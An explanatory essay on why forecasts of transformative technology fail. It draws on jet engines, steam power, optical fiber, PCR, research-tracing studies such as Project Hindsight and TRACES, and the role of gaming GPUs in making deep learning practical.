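# Why forecasts of transformative technology are unreliable: unexpected spillovers and the problem of naming what comes first

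## What a technology forecast can claim

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and methods people will have in the future, and when. Governments and companies use it to decide which research to fund and which threats to prepare for. According to the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its military. The most consequential forecasts concern transformative technologies, which change how a whole society lives and works, as the steam engine did.

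The Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg describes a failed forecast from 1940 in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged it impractical to power aircraft with gas turbines, engines in which hot gas spins a bladed wheel. The committee believed a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when the piston engines of the day weighed only slightly more than one. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

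That last figure may make the British engine look slightly better than it was. The engine was presumably Frank Whittle's W.1, which first flew in May 1941. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) gives it a weight of 623 pounds, a thrust of 850 pounds and a top speed of 338 miles per hour, or about 0.8 pounds per horsepower of thrust. Either number is a small fraction of 15. A jet had also already flown by the time the committee reported, though the Germans kept it secret. *Engines and Innovation*, a history that NASA (2023) has put online, records that Hans von Ohain's engine powered an airplane in Germany in August 1939, more than nine months before the report.

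The committee deserves more credit than the anecdote gives it, though. Its report to the Secretary of the Navy, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), was about ships. Simpson and Sawyer, two US Navy officers, recall in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (1950) that the committee studied the question for almost two years and recommended that the Navy start a gas turbine program. A weight of 15 pounds per horsepower was no great obstacle for a ship, since a destroyer's steam machinery weighed about 16. The committee also qualified its judgment about airplanes, saying the engine was hardly feasible for them "in its present state", according to a quotation in *Gas Turbine Technology in Aircraft Propulsion* (2015), a blog post by the engineering company SoftInWay.

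The committee described the turbines it knew, and its mistake was to treat that description as a guide to what engineers could build. Army Air Corps planners made the same mistake. *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)* (McCutcheon, 2023) traces their pessimism to giant industrial turbines that weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower. Yet in August 1940, two months after the committee reported, the aircraft maker Jack Northrop was offering the Navy a turbine with a guaranteed 1,500 horsepower and a weight below 3,000 pounds, or about 2 pounds per horsepower.

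### Five different claims

The National Academies define a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or rate of diffusion of something useful. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so it is useful to distinguish five claims, all of which people made about jet propulsion.

- That a capability will come at all. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards saw "no prospect whatsoever" that jet propulsion would be of practical value. The NASA history chapter *Exploring Unknown Technology* locates the error in Buckingham's assumptions and finds no fault with the analysis that followed. Buckingham took 250 miles per hour as the highest speed in view, and supposed that an aircraft turbine would be as heavy as an industrial one.
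- Which technology will supply it. In 1941 an American committee on jet propulsion backed a hybrid in which an ordinary piston engine drove a compressor inside a duct. Vannevar Bush, who had set the committee up, knew by July that Whittle's engine was much further along, but still expected the hybrid to prove "equally or more interesting" in the long run, as NASA recounts. The military ended the project early in 1943.
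- In what order things will arrive. The British engine designer Roy Fedden wrote in 1933 that a radically different power unit would probably appear in cars before it appeared in aircraft.
- When it will arrive. In April 1941 British enthusiasts told General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Corps, that piston engines would be gone from fighters in ten years and from all aircraft in another five. This is a dated forecast, one that gives a year, or a probability for each year, for a stated event. It was roughly right about new fighters and wrong about the rest: light airplanes still fly on pistons.
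- What people will use it for. In the mid-1930s engineers at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and at MIT reviewed an American proposal for a jet engine. They agreed that it would not work and that, if it did, there would be nothing useful for it to do, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Academy committee was right that gas turbines could drive ships, but wrong on other claims. By encouraging the naval turbine and discouraging the airborne one, it implied that ships would come first, but aircraft did. By 1950 jet fighters were in service, while Simpson and Sawyer were still arguing for a large naval installation and still meeting people who asked whether a gas turbine would work. The committee had compared weights, but durability also mattered. Engines of the time lasted about 500 hours, which was enough for an aircraft but not for a ship. Ships also already had good engines. The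 naval design that the two officers proposed in 1950 even relied on turbines adapted from the kind of aircraft engine the committee had thought infeasible.

### Where the parts come from

That kind of transfer is a spillover, a benefit that work in one field or industry brings to another that did not plan or pay for it. The jet engine itself had drawn on an earlier spillover. Piston engines lose power in thin air, so engineers added a supercharger, a compressor that forces more air into the cylinders. From 1917, Sanford Moss of General Electric developed a version driven by a turbine in the engine's exhaust. Over the years, the company got better at making compressors, turbines and heat-resistant alloys. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* says General Electric thus had "two-thirds of a turbojet" and lacked only the combustion chamber. That is why Arnold chose the company to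 copy Whittle's engine.

General Electric already had most of the parts of a jet engine, but that did not help its people foresee one. Moss had worked on gas turbines before the First World War and gave them up because the best design burned four times as much fuel per horsepower as a piston engine. When Whittle's engine reached the company in 1941, General Electric's supercharger experts had the plans and the reassembled engine in front of them. By Whittle's account in NASA's history, they still would not believe it would work until they saw it running.

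An enabling technology makes a larger change possible, as the turbojet did for high-speed flight. A complementary technology is a second invention without which the first is not much use for a given purpose. The turbojet's complement for flight close to the speed of sound was the swept-back wing, which the German aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann proposed in 1935, when wing specialists and engine specialists did not see how their fields fitted together.

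A route is one of several ways to reach the same capability. The turbojet and the American hybrid were two routes to flight without a propeller. Each route has prerequisites that must be met before it can succeed. The last one to be met is the bottleneck, because it determines when the route can succeed. For von Ohain, the bottleneck was combustion. A demonstration engine ran on hydrogen in March 1937, but no engine burned conventional fuel properly until early 1939, according to Invention & Technology.

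Two terms recur in dated forecasts about artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A forecast of AGI is mainly a claim about what a system can do, while a forecast of transformative AI also depends on what people do with the system and how fast they adopt it. The two could arrive years apart, in either order, since a narrower system might transform society before any system matched people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI also vary a good deal between forecasters, so two people who give different years may have different events in mind.

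### Uncertainty and ignorance

Some of these claims are harder to put odds on than others. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where probabilities can be measured, as with a roulette wheel, from what he called true uncertainty, where they can't. The weight of a future aircraft turbine was uncertain in this sense in 1940. Everyone understood what was being estimated, but engineers could disagree about whether it would be 15 pounds per horsepower or 2.

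Rosenberg thinks "uncertainty" understates how little people know about some questions concerning new technology. He prefers "ignorance" when decision makers lack "an even marginally informative probability distribution" over what might happen. His examples are the eventual uses of the laser and the computer. Most of those uses did not exist yet, so people had no complete list to assign probabilities to.

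It is uncertain whether a new technology will work, how far it will improve, which complementary inventions will appear, and what people will want from it. To decide rationally, someone would need to know how the answers to these questions are related as well as the odds on each one, and Rosenberg says that we know very little about this even in retrospect. These relationships matter a great deal for forecasting dates. For example, a route to a technology might have three prerequisites, each with a 50 percent chance of being ready by a given year. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 12.5 percent. If one underlying advance would deliver all three together, it is 50 percent. The same three estimates are consistent with both figures, and a spillover is the kind of event that delivers several advances together.

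Anyone can write down a probability for anything, and a forecaster who feels ignorant can always spread the probability thinly over many decades. Whether these probabilities carry any information is a separate question, which can be answered by comparing many of them with what happened.

### How to judge a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, that does little to prove the forecast wrong, because events with a true chance of 10 percent happen one time in ten. It is still some evidence against the forecast, and it favors a rival forecast of 50 percent by a factor of five. Buckingham's "no prospect whatsoever" can't be excused as bad luck in the same way, because it puts the chance at zero and a single useful jet refutes it.

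Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the events that the forecaster rates at 80 percent come true. Checking this takes many resolved questions, meaning questions whose answers are now known. With n independent questions, all at probability p, the share that comes true typically strays from p by about

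√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a forecaster gives ten events an 80 percent chance each, the standard error of the hit rate is 13 percentage points, so six or seven hits would be consistent with accurate forecasts. With a hundred events, the standard error is 4 points. It takes about 60 to 80 questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "80 percent" events happen 80 percent of the time from one whose "80 percent" events happen 70 percent of the time. Unlikely events require more questions, and distinguishing a true 1 percent chance from a true 2 percent chance takes several hundred.

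A well-calibrated forecast can also be nearly useless. If 30 percent of a set of inventions arrive on time, a forecaster who gives each one a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anybody which ones to expect. Scoring rules such as the Brier score account for this. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Saying 30 percent every time scores 0.21 here, while giving 90 percent to the inventions that arrived on time and 10 percent to the others scores 0.01.

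Forecasts of transformative technologies are hard to test this way because there are few such technologies, the forecasts take decades to resolve, and they are rarely independent. If the jet engine had failed, ten forecasts about its uses would all have failed with it. Collections of famous blunders do not solve this problem. Rosenberg calls his own evidence anecdotal and says that he deliberately chose innovations that turned out to be important. He also notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. A committee that rejected every proposal would therefore be right most of the time, but wrong about the cases that end up in histories of technology.

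The National Academies propose a more forgiving standard, under which a forecast succeeds if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, even if the forecast was inaccurate. This test is sensible for people who commission forecasts, but less useful for judging how much to trust a predicted date.

The thesis to be tested is that unexpected spillovers make it hard to predict which technology will come first and in what year. This is narrower than the claim that the future is unpredictable, because a forecaster could correctly predict that a capability is coming, or extend a measured trend with some success, and still get the route and the date wrong. Evidence that forecasters are well calibrated on order and timing would weaken the thesis. So would evidence that most of their misses had more ordinary causes, such as overconfidence or, as in 1940, not knowing what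 someone in another country had already built.

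## How inventions made for one purpose enable another

Spillovers work in at least four ways, and each makes a different part of a forecast unreliable. The simplest is that people find a new use for an invention. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for irregular heartbeats and angina. According to Rosenberg, they later prescribed the drugs for more than 20 conditions, including gastrointestinal bleeding and alcoholism. Someone forecasting treatments for alcoholism would have had no reason to follow heart research.

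Sometimes an invention already exists but lacks a complement, which then arrives from another industry. The first electronic digital computer, the ENIAC, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes. Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers could probably satisfy world demand, and Rosenberg points out that this was a reasonable estimate for machines like the ENIAC. The transistor, which came from the telephone industry, made that estimate obsolete. Rosenberg explains in a later essay, BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, that the transistor's inventors wanted to replace the hot, unreliable vacuum tubes in telephone equipment. The New York Times reported the invention on an inside page and suggested that it might lead to better hearing aids.

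Customers in another market can also pay for the work that makes a component good or cheap. Rosenberg suggests that computers have done at least as much for commercial aviation as the industry's own research and development. Aircraft manufacturers use them to design wings, and airlines use them to sell seats and choose routes that take advantage of high-altitude winds. Better routes alone probably save over a billion dollars of fuel a year. Customers outside aviation had paid for most of the work that made those computers powerful. Video gamers later helped artificial intelligence in the same way by paying for better graphics chips.

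Finally, a discovery in one field can open up another. Around 1930 Karl Jansky was looking for the causes of static on Bell's overseas radiotelephone service. In 1932 he reported three sources: nearby thunderstorms, distant thunderstorms and a steady hiss of unknown origin. The hiss came from space, and its discovery was the start of radio astronomy. In 1964 two other Bell researchers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, were measuring noise in a receiving system when they found the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

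Most important technologies draw on several of these at once.

### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine, and for a long time people thought of the steam engine only as a pump. That was fair, because his engine burned so much coal that it suited coal mines best, and its beam only rocked up and down.

James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine in 1769 but could not get a cylinder accurate enough to keep steam from leaking past the piston. The solution came from John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who patented an accurate way to bore cannon in 1774 and soon afterwards built a machine that could bore Watt's cylinders.

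By 1781 informed people disagreed about what the steam engine was for. Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, thought the market among Cornish mines was limited and that mills would be the next customers. That year John Smeaton, Britain's leading civil engineer, advised against driving a flour mill directly from a steam engine. He thought the engine's rocking beam could never turn a millstone as steadily as a water wheel, and preferred to use the engine to pump water onto a wheel. Watt found a way to produce smooth rotation, and steam engines spread to textile factories and iron mills, as Boulton had expected.

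Transport needed a smaller engine that worked at higher pressure. Richard Trevithick ran a locomotive on rails in 1804, but people misjudged what railroads would do even after they were in business. Rosenberg writes that in the 1830s and 1840s people saw railroads as feeders for the canals, useful where the ground was too rough for a canal. In the United States, steam was used mainly for transport before it was used mainly for manufacturing, so a forecaster who relied on the order of events in British factories would have got the American order wrong.

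In the 1880s steam engines began to drive dynamos, which generate electricity. Some consequences came almost at once, such as an electrochemical industry that used cheap electricity to make aluminum. Factories changed much more slowly. Only 25 percent of American factories used electric power in 1910, compared with 75 percent in 1930. Owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors, and many waited until the old plant wore out. Steam engines eventually gave way to electricity in factories and to steam turbines in power stations.

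Good information about customers helped Boulton correctly predict the engine's next use. Predicting the use after that would have been much harder, because it depended on inventions that did not yet exist. Michael Faraday did not discover how to generate a current by moving a magnet until 1831, so nobody in 1781 could have predicted when factories would run on electricity.

### The laser and optical fiber

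Albert Einstein worked out the physics behind the laser in 1916, but Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow didn't describe how to build one until the late 1950s. Townes was a consultant to Bell Labs, whose patent lawyers at first refused to file an application. According to Townes, whom Rosenberg quotes, their reason was that light waves "had never been of any importance to communications".

The lawyers were right about the past, and they soon changed their minds. Bell's patent, granted in 1960, has the word "communications" in its title, so by then Bell could see that a laser might carry telephone calls. But Bell still had no good way to get the light from one place to another, because fog and rain block a beam in open air.

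Optical fiber already existed, and doctors were the first to make much use of it. In the early 1960s they began to look into the stomach with fiber endoscopes, flexible instruments that carry an image along a bundle of glass threads. The light in an endoscope has to travel only a meter or so. For telephony it has to travel kilometers, and the difference is enormous because glass absorbs a constant fraction of the light in each meter. Engineers measure this loss in decibels per kilometer. If a fiber loses α decibels per kilometer, the fraction of light that remains after L kilometers is

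10^(−αL/10).

A typical fiber of the time lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometer. About 79 percent of the light remained after one meter, which was plenty for an endoscope, but only 1 percent remained after 20 meters and effectively none after a kilometer.

In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, at a British telecommunications laboratory, argued that impurities caused most of this loss. They calculated that a fiber would be good enough for telephony if it lost less than 20 decibels per kilometer, which means that more than 1 percent of the light survives each kilometer. The glassmaker Corning produced such a fiber in 1970.

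Informed people were still slow to change their expectations. Bell had planned to use a hollow metal pipe carrying very short radio waves as its next high-capacity line, and it was still testing one in the mid-1970s, when it also began field trials of fiber. Rosenberg mentions an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that does not discuss fiber at all. In 1988 the first transatlantic fiber cable could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. Fiber also damaged the prospects of communication satellites, which had seemed very good until the 1980s.

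A forecaster in 1960 could have predicted that telephone traffic would grow and require new transmission technology. To predict that the technology would be optical fiber, the forecaster would have had to follow both laser physics and the purity of glass, and ignore the pipe that the world's leading telephone company was developing for the same purpose.

### A bacterium from a hot spring

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA. A technician heats the DNA to about 95°C to separate its two strands. As the mixture cools, short pieces of synthetic DNA called primers attach to the strands and mark where copying begins. An enzyme called a polymerase then builds a matching strand for each one. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Forensic laboratories and hospitals depend on PCR to detect tiny traces of DNA.

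Most polymerases do not survive the heating step in PCR. The one that made PCR practical came from a bacterium discovered in research unrelated to copying DNA. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock was studying life in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. He and Hudson Freeze described the bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, in 1969 and deposited it in a public culture collection. It interested microbiologists because it grew well at 70°C, and they wanted to know how hot an environment could be and still support life.

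In 1971 Kjell Kleppe and colleagues, working with the chemist Har Gobind Khorana, described something very close to PCR. They proposed separating the DNA strands, attaching two primers, copying the DNA and repeating the process, and they noted that each round would need a fresh dose of enzyme. In 1976 Alice Chien and two colleagues in Cincinnati purified a polymerase from *Thermus aquaticus* that worked best at 80°C. This enzyme could remove the need for fresh doses, but apparently nobody combined the two published findings for about a decade.

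Kary Mullis, a chemist at the biotechnology company Cetus, conceived of PCR independently in 1983. At first he and his Cetus colleagues used a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli* and added more by hand after every heating. They then tried the hot-spring enzyme, which lasted through the whole process and made PCR easy to automate. They described its use in a 1988 paper, and Mullis won a Nobel Prize for PCR in 1993.

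The delay came from missing knowledge and tools as well as a failure to read the right journals. In 1971 biologists knew very few DNA sequences, so they could seldom say which primers to make, and making primers was slow. Good sequencing methods arrived in 1977, and machines that made short DNA strands followed a few years later. Without Brock, someone would probably have found another heat-resistant microbe once there was a reason to look for one. The hot spring research therefore affected when PCR arrived more than whether it arrived.

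### Why specialists miss the connection

In *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, the economist Timothy Bresnahan (2010) explains this kind of delay by distinguishing what people know about their own industry from what they know about others. Inventors usually understand their own costs, techniques and customers, but they know much less about what someone in another industry needs or might be able to invent. Bresnahan calls this scarcer kind of knowledge entrepreneurial.

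In a simplified version of Bresnahan's model, an inventor expects to gain

VλK − r,

where V is the value that the invention creates, λ is the share of it that the inventor can keep, K is the probability that the inventor gives to that value coming about, and r is the cost of the research. Suppose that two inventions would each cost 10 to develop, that either would be worth 6 alone, and that together they would be worth 40. If the inventors know about each other and split the proceeds, each receives 20 and both projects go ahead. If neither knows that the other invention is possible, each compares a cost of 10 with a value of 6 and does nothing. Stronger patents do not help, because they offer a larger share of a gain that the inventor does not expect.

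Bresnahan argues that important technologies often get around this problem by a "circuitous route". Someone first develops the technology for a narrow use that pays for itself. Once it is on sale, people in other industries can see it and only have to think of a new use for it. The steam engine fits this pattern, since its use in pumping mines paid for the early versions. Bresnahan's own example is the computer. Rosenberg reports that as late as 1956 Howard Aiken, a computing pioneer, doubted that a machine for solving differential equations would also suit a department store's billing. Aiken said that if it did, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

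Biologists use the word "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one function, or for none, and later took on another. The standard example is feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. In a 2004 article, Nicholas Dew, Saras Sarasvathy and Sankaran Venkataraman argue that technologies change function in the same way. Every object has properties its designer never thought about, and nobody can list in advance all the uses those properties might have.

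If Bresnahan is right, each piece of the relevant knowledge is known to someone, and a forecaster could improve by consulting people from more fields. PCR looks like such a case, at least after 1976. If Dew and colleagues are right, nobody could have mentioned some uses, however many people the forecaster asked. In 1916, laser eye surgery might have been one of these. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a forecaster has to know which fields to consult. Bresnahan also concedes that two experts who discuss a joint invention in good faith may get nowhere, because each half is still too hypothetical.

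Specialists' habits also make new uses harder to foresee. Rosenberg observes that people tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to serve ships and other places that wires could not reach, and did not think of broadcasting. Outsiders may find it easier to break such habits. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) reviews research on outsiders and reports that they benefit from being free of a field's conventions. It also reports that scientists who move to a very different field can lose impact, perhaps because established researchers are slow to recognize their work. So even someone who sees a connection early may need time to convince the specialists.

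### The problem of selection

These three cases do not show that spillovers are common, because all of them, like Rosenberg's examples, are successes. Thousands of microbiologists have described organisms that turned out to have no particular use, and historians rarely write about that work.

A second, less obvious bias arises because every technology has a very large number of ancestors. A historian who starts with PCR and works backward is almost certain to find an ancestor that had nothing to do with copying DNA, and may give it most of the attention because the planned work, such as years of effort at Cetus to make the reaction reliable, makes a duller story. A fair test would choose the advances by a rule, trace all their important ancestors, and count how many came from somewhere unexpected. Several groups have tried roughly this since the 1960s and got very different answers.

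### Counting the ancestors of weapons

The US Department of Defense made the first large attempt to trace technologies back to their origins. Its researchers selected 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers looked in each one for science or technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had not used. They then traced each item back to "events" in which someone had a new idea and tested it. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, covers 710 of these events.

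Most of the events were planned work. In 61 percent of them, researchers were trying to meet a requirement of a specific system. More than 85 percent of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. The funding figures are consistent with this. Between 1945 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If useful knowledge had been proportional to spending, nearly 40 percent of it would have come from those other sources, but the department had supported 95 percent of it, directly or indirectly.

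These numbers count heavily against the view that technology advances mostly by happy accident, but they do not show that the advances were predictable. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary in the journal *Science*, compared the new weapons with ones that had done the same job 10 to 20 years earlier. Only 10 percent of the innovations in the new weapons had existed when engineers designed the old ones, so anyone forecasting the new weapons at that point would have been missing the other 90 percent.

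Engineers could not identify all the knowledge they would need even when they were about to start development. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering notes that in at least three cases, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, development began after assurances that all the necessary knowledge was in hand. The dates of the events show that it was not. About 41 percent of the events for Lance took place after development had started, as did 60 percent of those for Minuteman II. The report attributes this to engineers who extrapolated too optimistically from experience.

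Spillovers between weapons were also very common, with more than 80 percent of the events finding a use in more than one weapon system. Scientific work on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor electronics was especially widely used. Researchers did most of that work independently of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew the weapon designers' problems. Several of the important scientific contributions came from people who disagreed with the recognized experts and had to leave their group and find new funding.

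Hindsight had large limitations, which its director mostly acknowledged. The teams had about three months for each system, and by their own estimate they found only a third to a half of the events that a more thorough search would have found. They counted only work done since the Second World War. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) also points out that Hindsight gave every event the same weight. It credited only a handful of events to basic science, but one of these was the transistor, which counted the same as a minor improvement to a torpedo.

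### A longer view of civilian inventions

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES, examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. It divided the events that led to them into research with no practical mission, research with a practical mission, and development.

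IEEE Technology and Society Magazine reports that about 70 percent of the events in TRACES were research without a mission. The tracings went back as far as the 1850s. Ferrites, for example, are magnetic ceramics that early computers used as memory. Their history in TRACES starts in 1895 with work on crystal chemistry that was not aimed at building computer memory. It then passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

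The simplest reason why TRACES and Hindsight disagree is that they looked back over different periods. According to figures in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70 percent of the research without a mission was complete 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the research with a mission. A study that looks back only 20 years will therefore miss much more of the research without a mission. As a rough calculation, suppose that 70 of every 100 events had no mission and that the other 30 had the same timing as mission-oriented research. The last 20 years before the innovation would then include 21 events without a mission and about 19 others. The share without a mission would fall from 70 to 53 percent, and a 10-year limit would reduce it to 48 percent.

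That is a large effect, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained, since Hindsight found so little basic science. The choice of technologies probably explains some of the rest. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that Hindsight studied weapons, many of which built on technology that was already highly developed, while TRACES studied civilian inventions that were fairly new. TRACES also stopped counting once each innovation had appeared, so it left out later improvements, which tend to be practical work. The sponsors may also have influenced the findings. The Department of Defense, which ran Hindsight, concluded that the research it paid for was the most useful to it, while TRACES, done for the National Science Foundation, found that basic research was essential.

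Both studies classified research mainly by its purpose, which is an imperfect guide to whether anyone expected the result. Jansky's work on static had a practical purpose, but its most important consequence was for astronomy. The transistor was developed for the telephone system, but it also helped missile designers, which nobody had planned. Rosenberg considers it hopeless to separate basic from applied research by the researcher's intent, because the resulting knowledge is so unpredictable. If he is right, Hindsight's 61 percent includes some spillovers, and the 70 percent in TRACES includes some research that people in the relevant industry were following closely.

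### The same dispute in medicine

The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that governments would apply Hindsight's conclusions to medical research, and in 1976 they published their own study in *Science*. They asked physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, had a second group of specialists vote on them, and kept the top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With 144 consultants, they identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances required. They examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as essential.

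Comroe and Dripps reported that 62 percent of the essential articles described basic research. More relevant to spillovers, 41 percent of the articles were not clinically oriented, meaning that their authors never suggested the work might bear on a human disease. This test was strict, since even a brief mention of an interest in diagnosis or treatment made an article clinical, unless it was speculation at the end. Their definition of basic research was generous and included any study that sought the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researcher had patients in mind.

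Richard Smith, who later edited the *British Medical Journal*, criticized the study in 1987 for not explaining how its authors chose their experts and articles. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies and gave up. They concluded that the original study, as published, was not repeatable or reliable.

Like every study of this kind, theirs had to decide how far back to trace an advance. For example, giving steroids to women who are likely to deliver early helps the baby's lungs to mature. Clinicians had known this for some time, but the treatment became widespread only after researchers pooled the results of several trials, so the statistical method for pooling trials was essential to the advance. If that method counts as an ancestor, then so might a good deal of mathematics and engineering, and there is no obvious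 place to stop. The researcher's decision about where to stop largely determines the percentage.

Grant and colleagues then tried a more mechanical approach. They took recent articles on five advances in newborn care, collected everything those articles cited, kept the most cited 5 percent and repeated the process until they had four generations of articles. Only 2 to 21 percent of the research they found this way was basic, compared with 62 percent for Comroe and Dripps. They rightly warn readers not to make too much of the result. Doctors mostly cite other doctors, so keeping only the most cited articles at each step could easily discard a crucial physics or chemistry paper that few doctors had read. The two studies also covered different medical fields and defined basic research differently. Neither figure seems reliable enough to establish how much of the research behind medical advances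 is basic.

### Surprise in millions of papers

All these studies start from a success and work backward, so they cannot show how often unusual research fails. Computers make it possible to start instead with everything researchers published and see what became of it. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analyzed almost 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

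They treated each paper as a combination of keywords, and also as a combination of the journals it cited. For each year they trained a model on earlier publications and used it to estimate how likely every combination was. The expected number of papers with a particular combination h is

λₕ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × Π_i r_i,

where i runs over the keywords in the combination, θ_id is the probability that keyword i belongs to field d, and r_i measures how popular the keyword is. The first part of the formula is large when the keywords belong together. Suppose that there are two fields and that two keywords each have a 0.9 probability of belonging to the first. The sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If one of the keywords probably belongs to the other field instead, the sum drops to 0.18. A paper is surprising when its λ is low.

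Most research is unsurprising by this standard. A year ahead, the model could tell a real combination of keywords from a random one more than 95 percent of the time. This is much easier than predicting what a paper will discover, but the result suggests that scientists usually stay close to what they and their neighbors already know.

The exceptions had unusually large effects. Shi and Evans called a paper a hit if it was among the 10 percent most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Papers with the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely, and papers that were surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, with nearly half becoming hits. Papers by researchers with varied careers or by mixed teams were somewhat more likely to be hits. The association was stronger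 for what Shi and Evans call expeditions, in which researchers from one field publish a solution for readers in a distant one. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to produce a hit.

The study is limited as evidence about technology in two ways. First, the effect was weaker for patents, which are closer to the subject of most technology forecasts. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as a random one to be hits, but expeditions into distant fields made no significant difference. Second, the data include only published or patented work. A strange idea that gets past skeptical reviewers is probably better than the average strange idea, which would make the true odds for unusual research worse than these figures.

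A high hit rate among surprising papers also does not mean that most hits are surprising. If the most surprising papers made up 1 percent of all papers and half of them were hits, they would supply only 5 percent of all hits.

Other citation studies disagree about whether interdisciplinary research has more impact. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (2015) cites earlier work in which interdisciplinary physics programs in the Netherlands had less impact than programs at the core of physics. But its own study of 9.2 million interdisciplinary articles found that 69.9 percent of the pairings between fields were associated with higher citation impact, according to *International Research Collaboration* (2018). These findings may be compatible if unusual combinations produce both more failures and more great successes. A study of averages could then find a disadvantage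 while a study of the top 10 percent finds a large advantage.

### What the percentages mean for a forecaster

The people who commissioned the historical studies wanted to know how to divide a research budget, and the share of advances from each source is the right measure for that purpose. A forecaster has a different problem, because a single part from an unexpected source can be the bottleneck and make a predicted date wrong.

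Even Hindsight, which gives the lowest estimate of outside help, implies that new systems will often need some. Its 710 events average about 35 per system. Suppose that each event had a 5 percent chance of coming from work that the Department of Defense had not supported, and that the events were independent. The chance that a system needed at least one such event would be 1 − 0.95³⁵, or 83 percent. If the teams found only half of the events, it would be about 97 percent. Assuming independence probably makes these figures too high, because outside contributions probably clustered in some systems. The department's planners may also have known about some of the outside work. But the calculation shows how spillovers could be a small minority of all advances and still matter to most new technologies.

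## How video game chips made deep learning practical

Deep learning, the method behind today's best-known AI systems, needed chips and data that AI researchers did not produce. Video gamers paid for the chips, and most of the data came from people who were putting photographs and text on the web for their own reasons.

Deep learning means training artificial neural networks that have many layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The output of unit j is

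y_j = f(Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j),

where x_i is the i-th input, w_ij is the weight on it, b_j is a constant, and f is the function, which might replace negative totals with zero. Training means finding weights that make the last layer give the right answers. In backpropagation, the standard method, a program measures the error in the output, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and changes every weight a little to make the error smaller.

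### The same arithmetic

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units takes a million multiplications to process one image, and training goes through thousands or millions of images many times. But the layer's 1,000 totals don't depend on each other, so a machine with enough arithmetic circuits can compute them all at once.

Drawing a video game takes the same kind of work. To show a scene from the player's position, the computer multiplies the coordinates of each object's corners by a small table of numbers that describes where the camera is. It then finds the color of each pixel, mostly by multiplying and adding values for light and surface texture. A screen has about a million pixels, and the computer can usually color each one without knowing the colors of the others.

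An ordinary processor, or CPU, is better than a graphics chip, or GPU, at programs in which each step depends on the one before. Its designers use much of the chip to control which instructions run next and to store recent data nearby. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) explains that a GPU uses many more of its transistors for arithmetic. The graphics card in the paper had 240 simple cores, while the CPU it was compared with had two.

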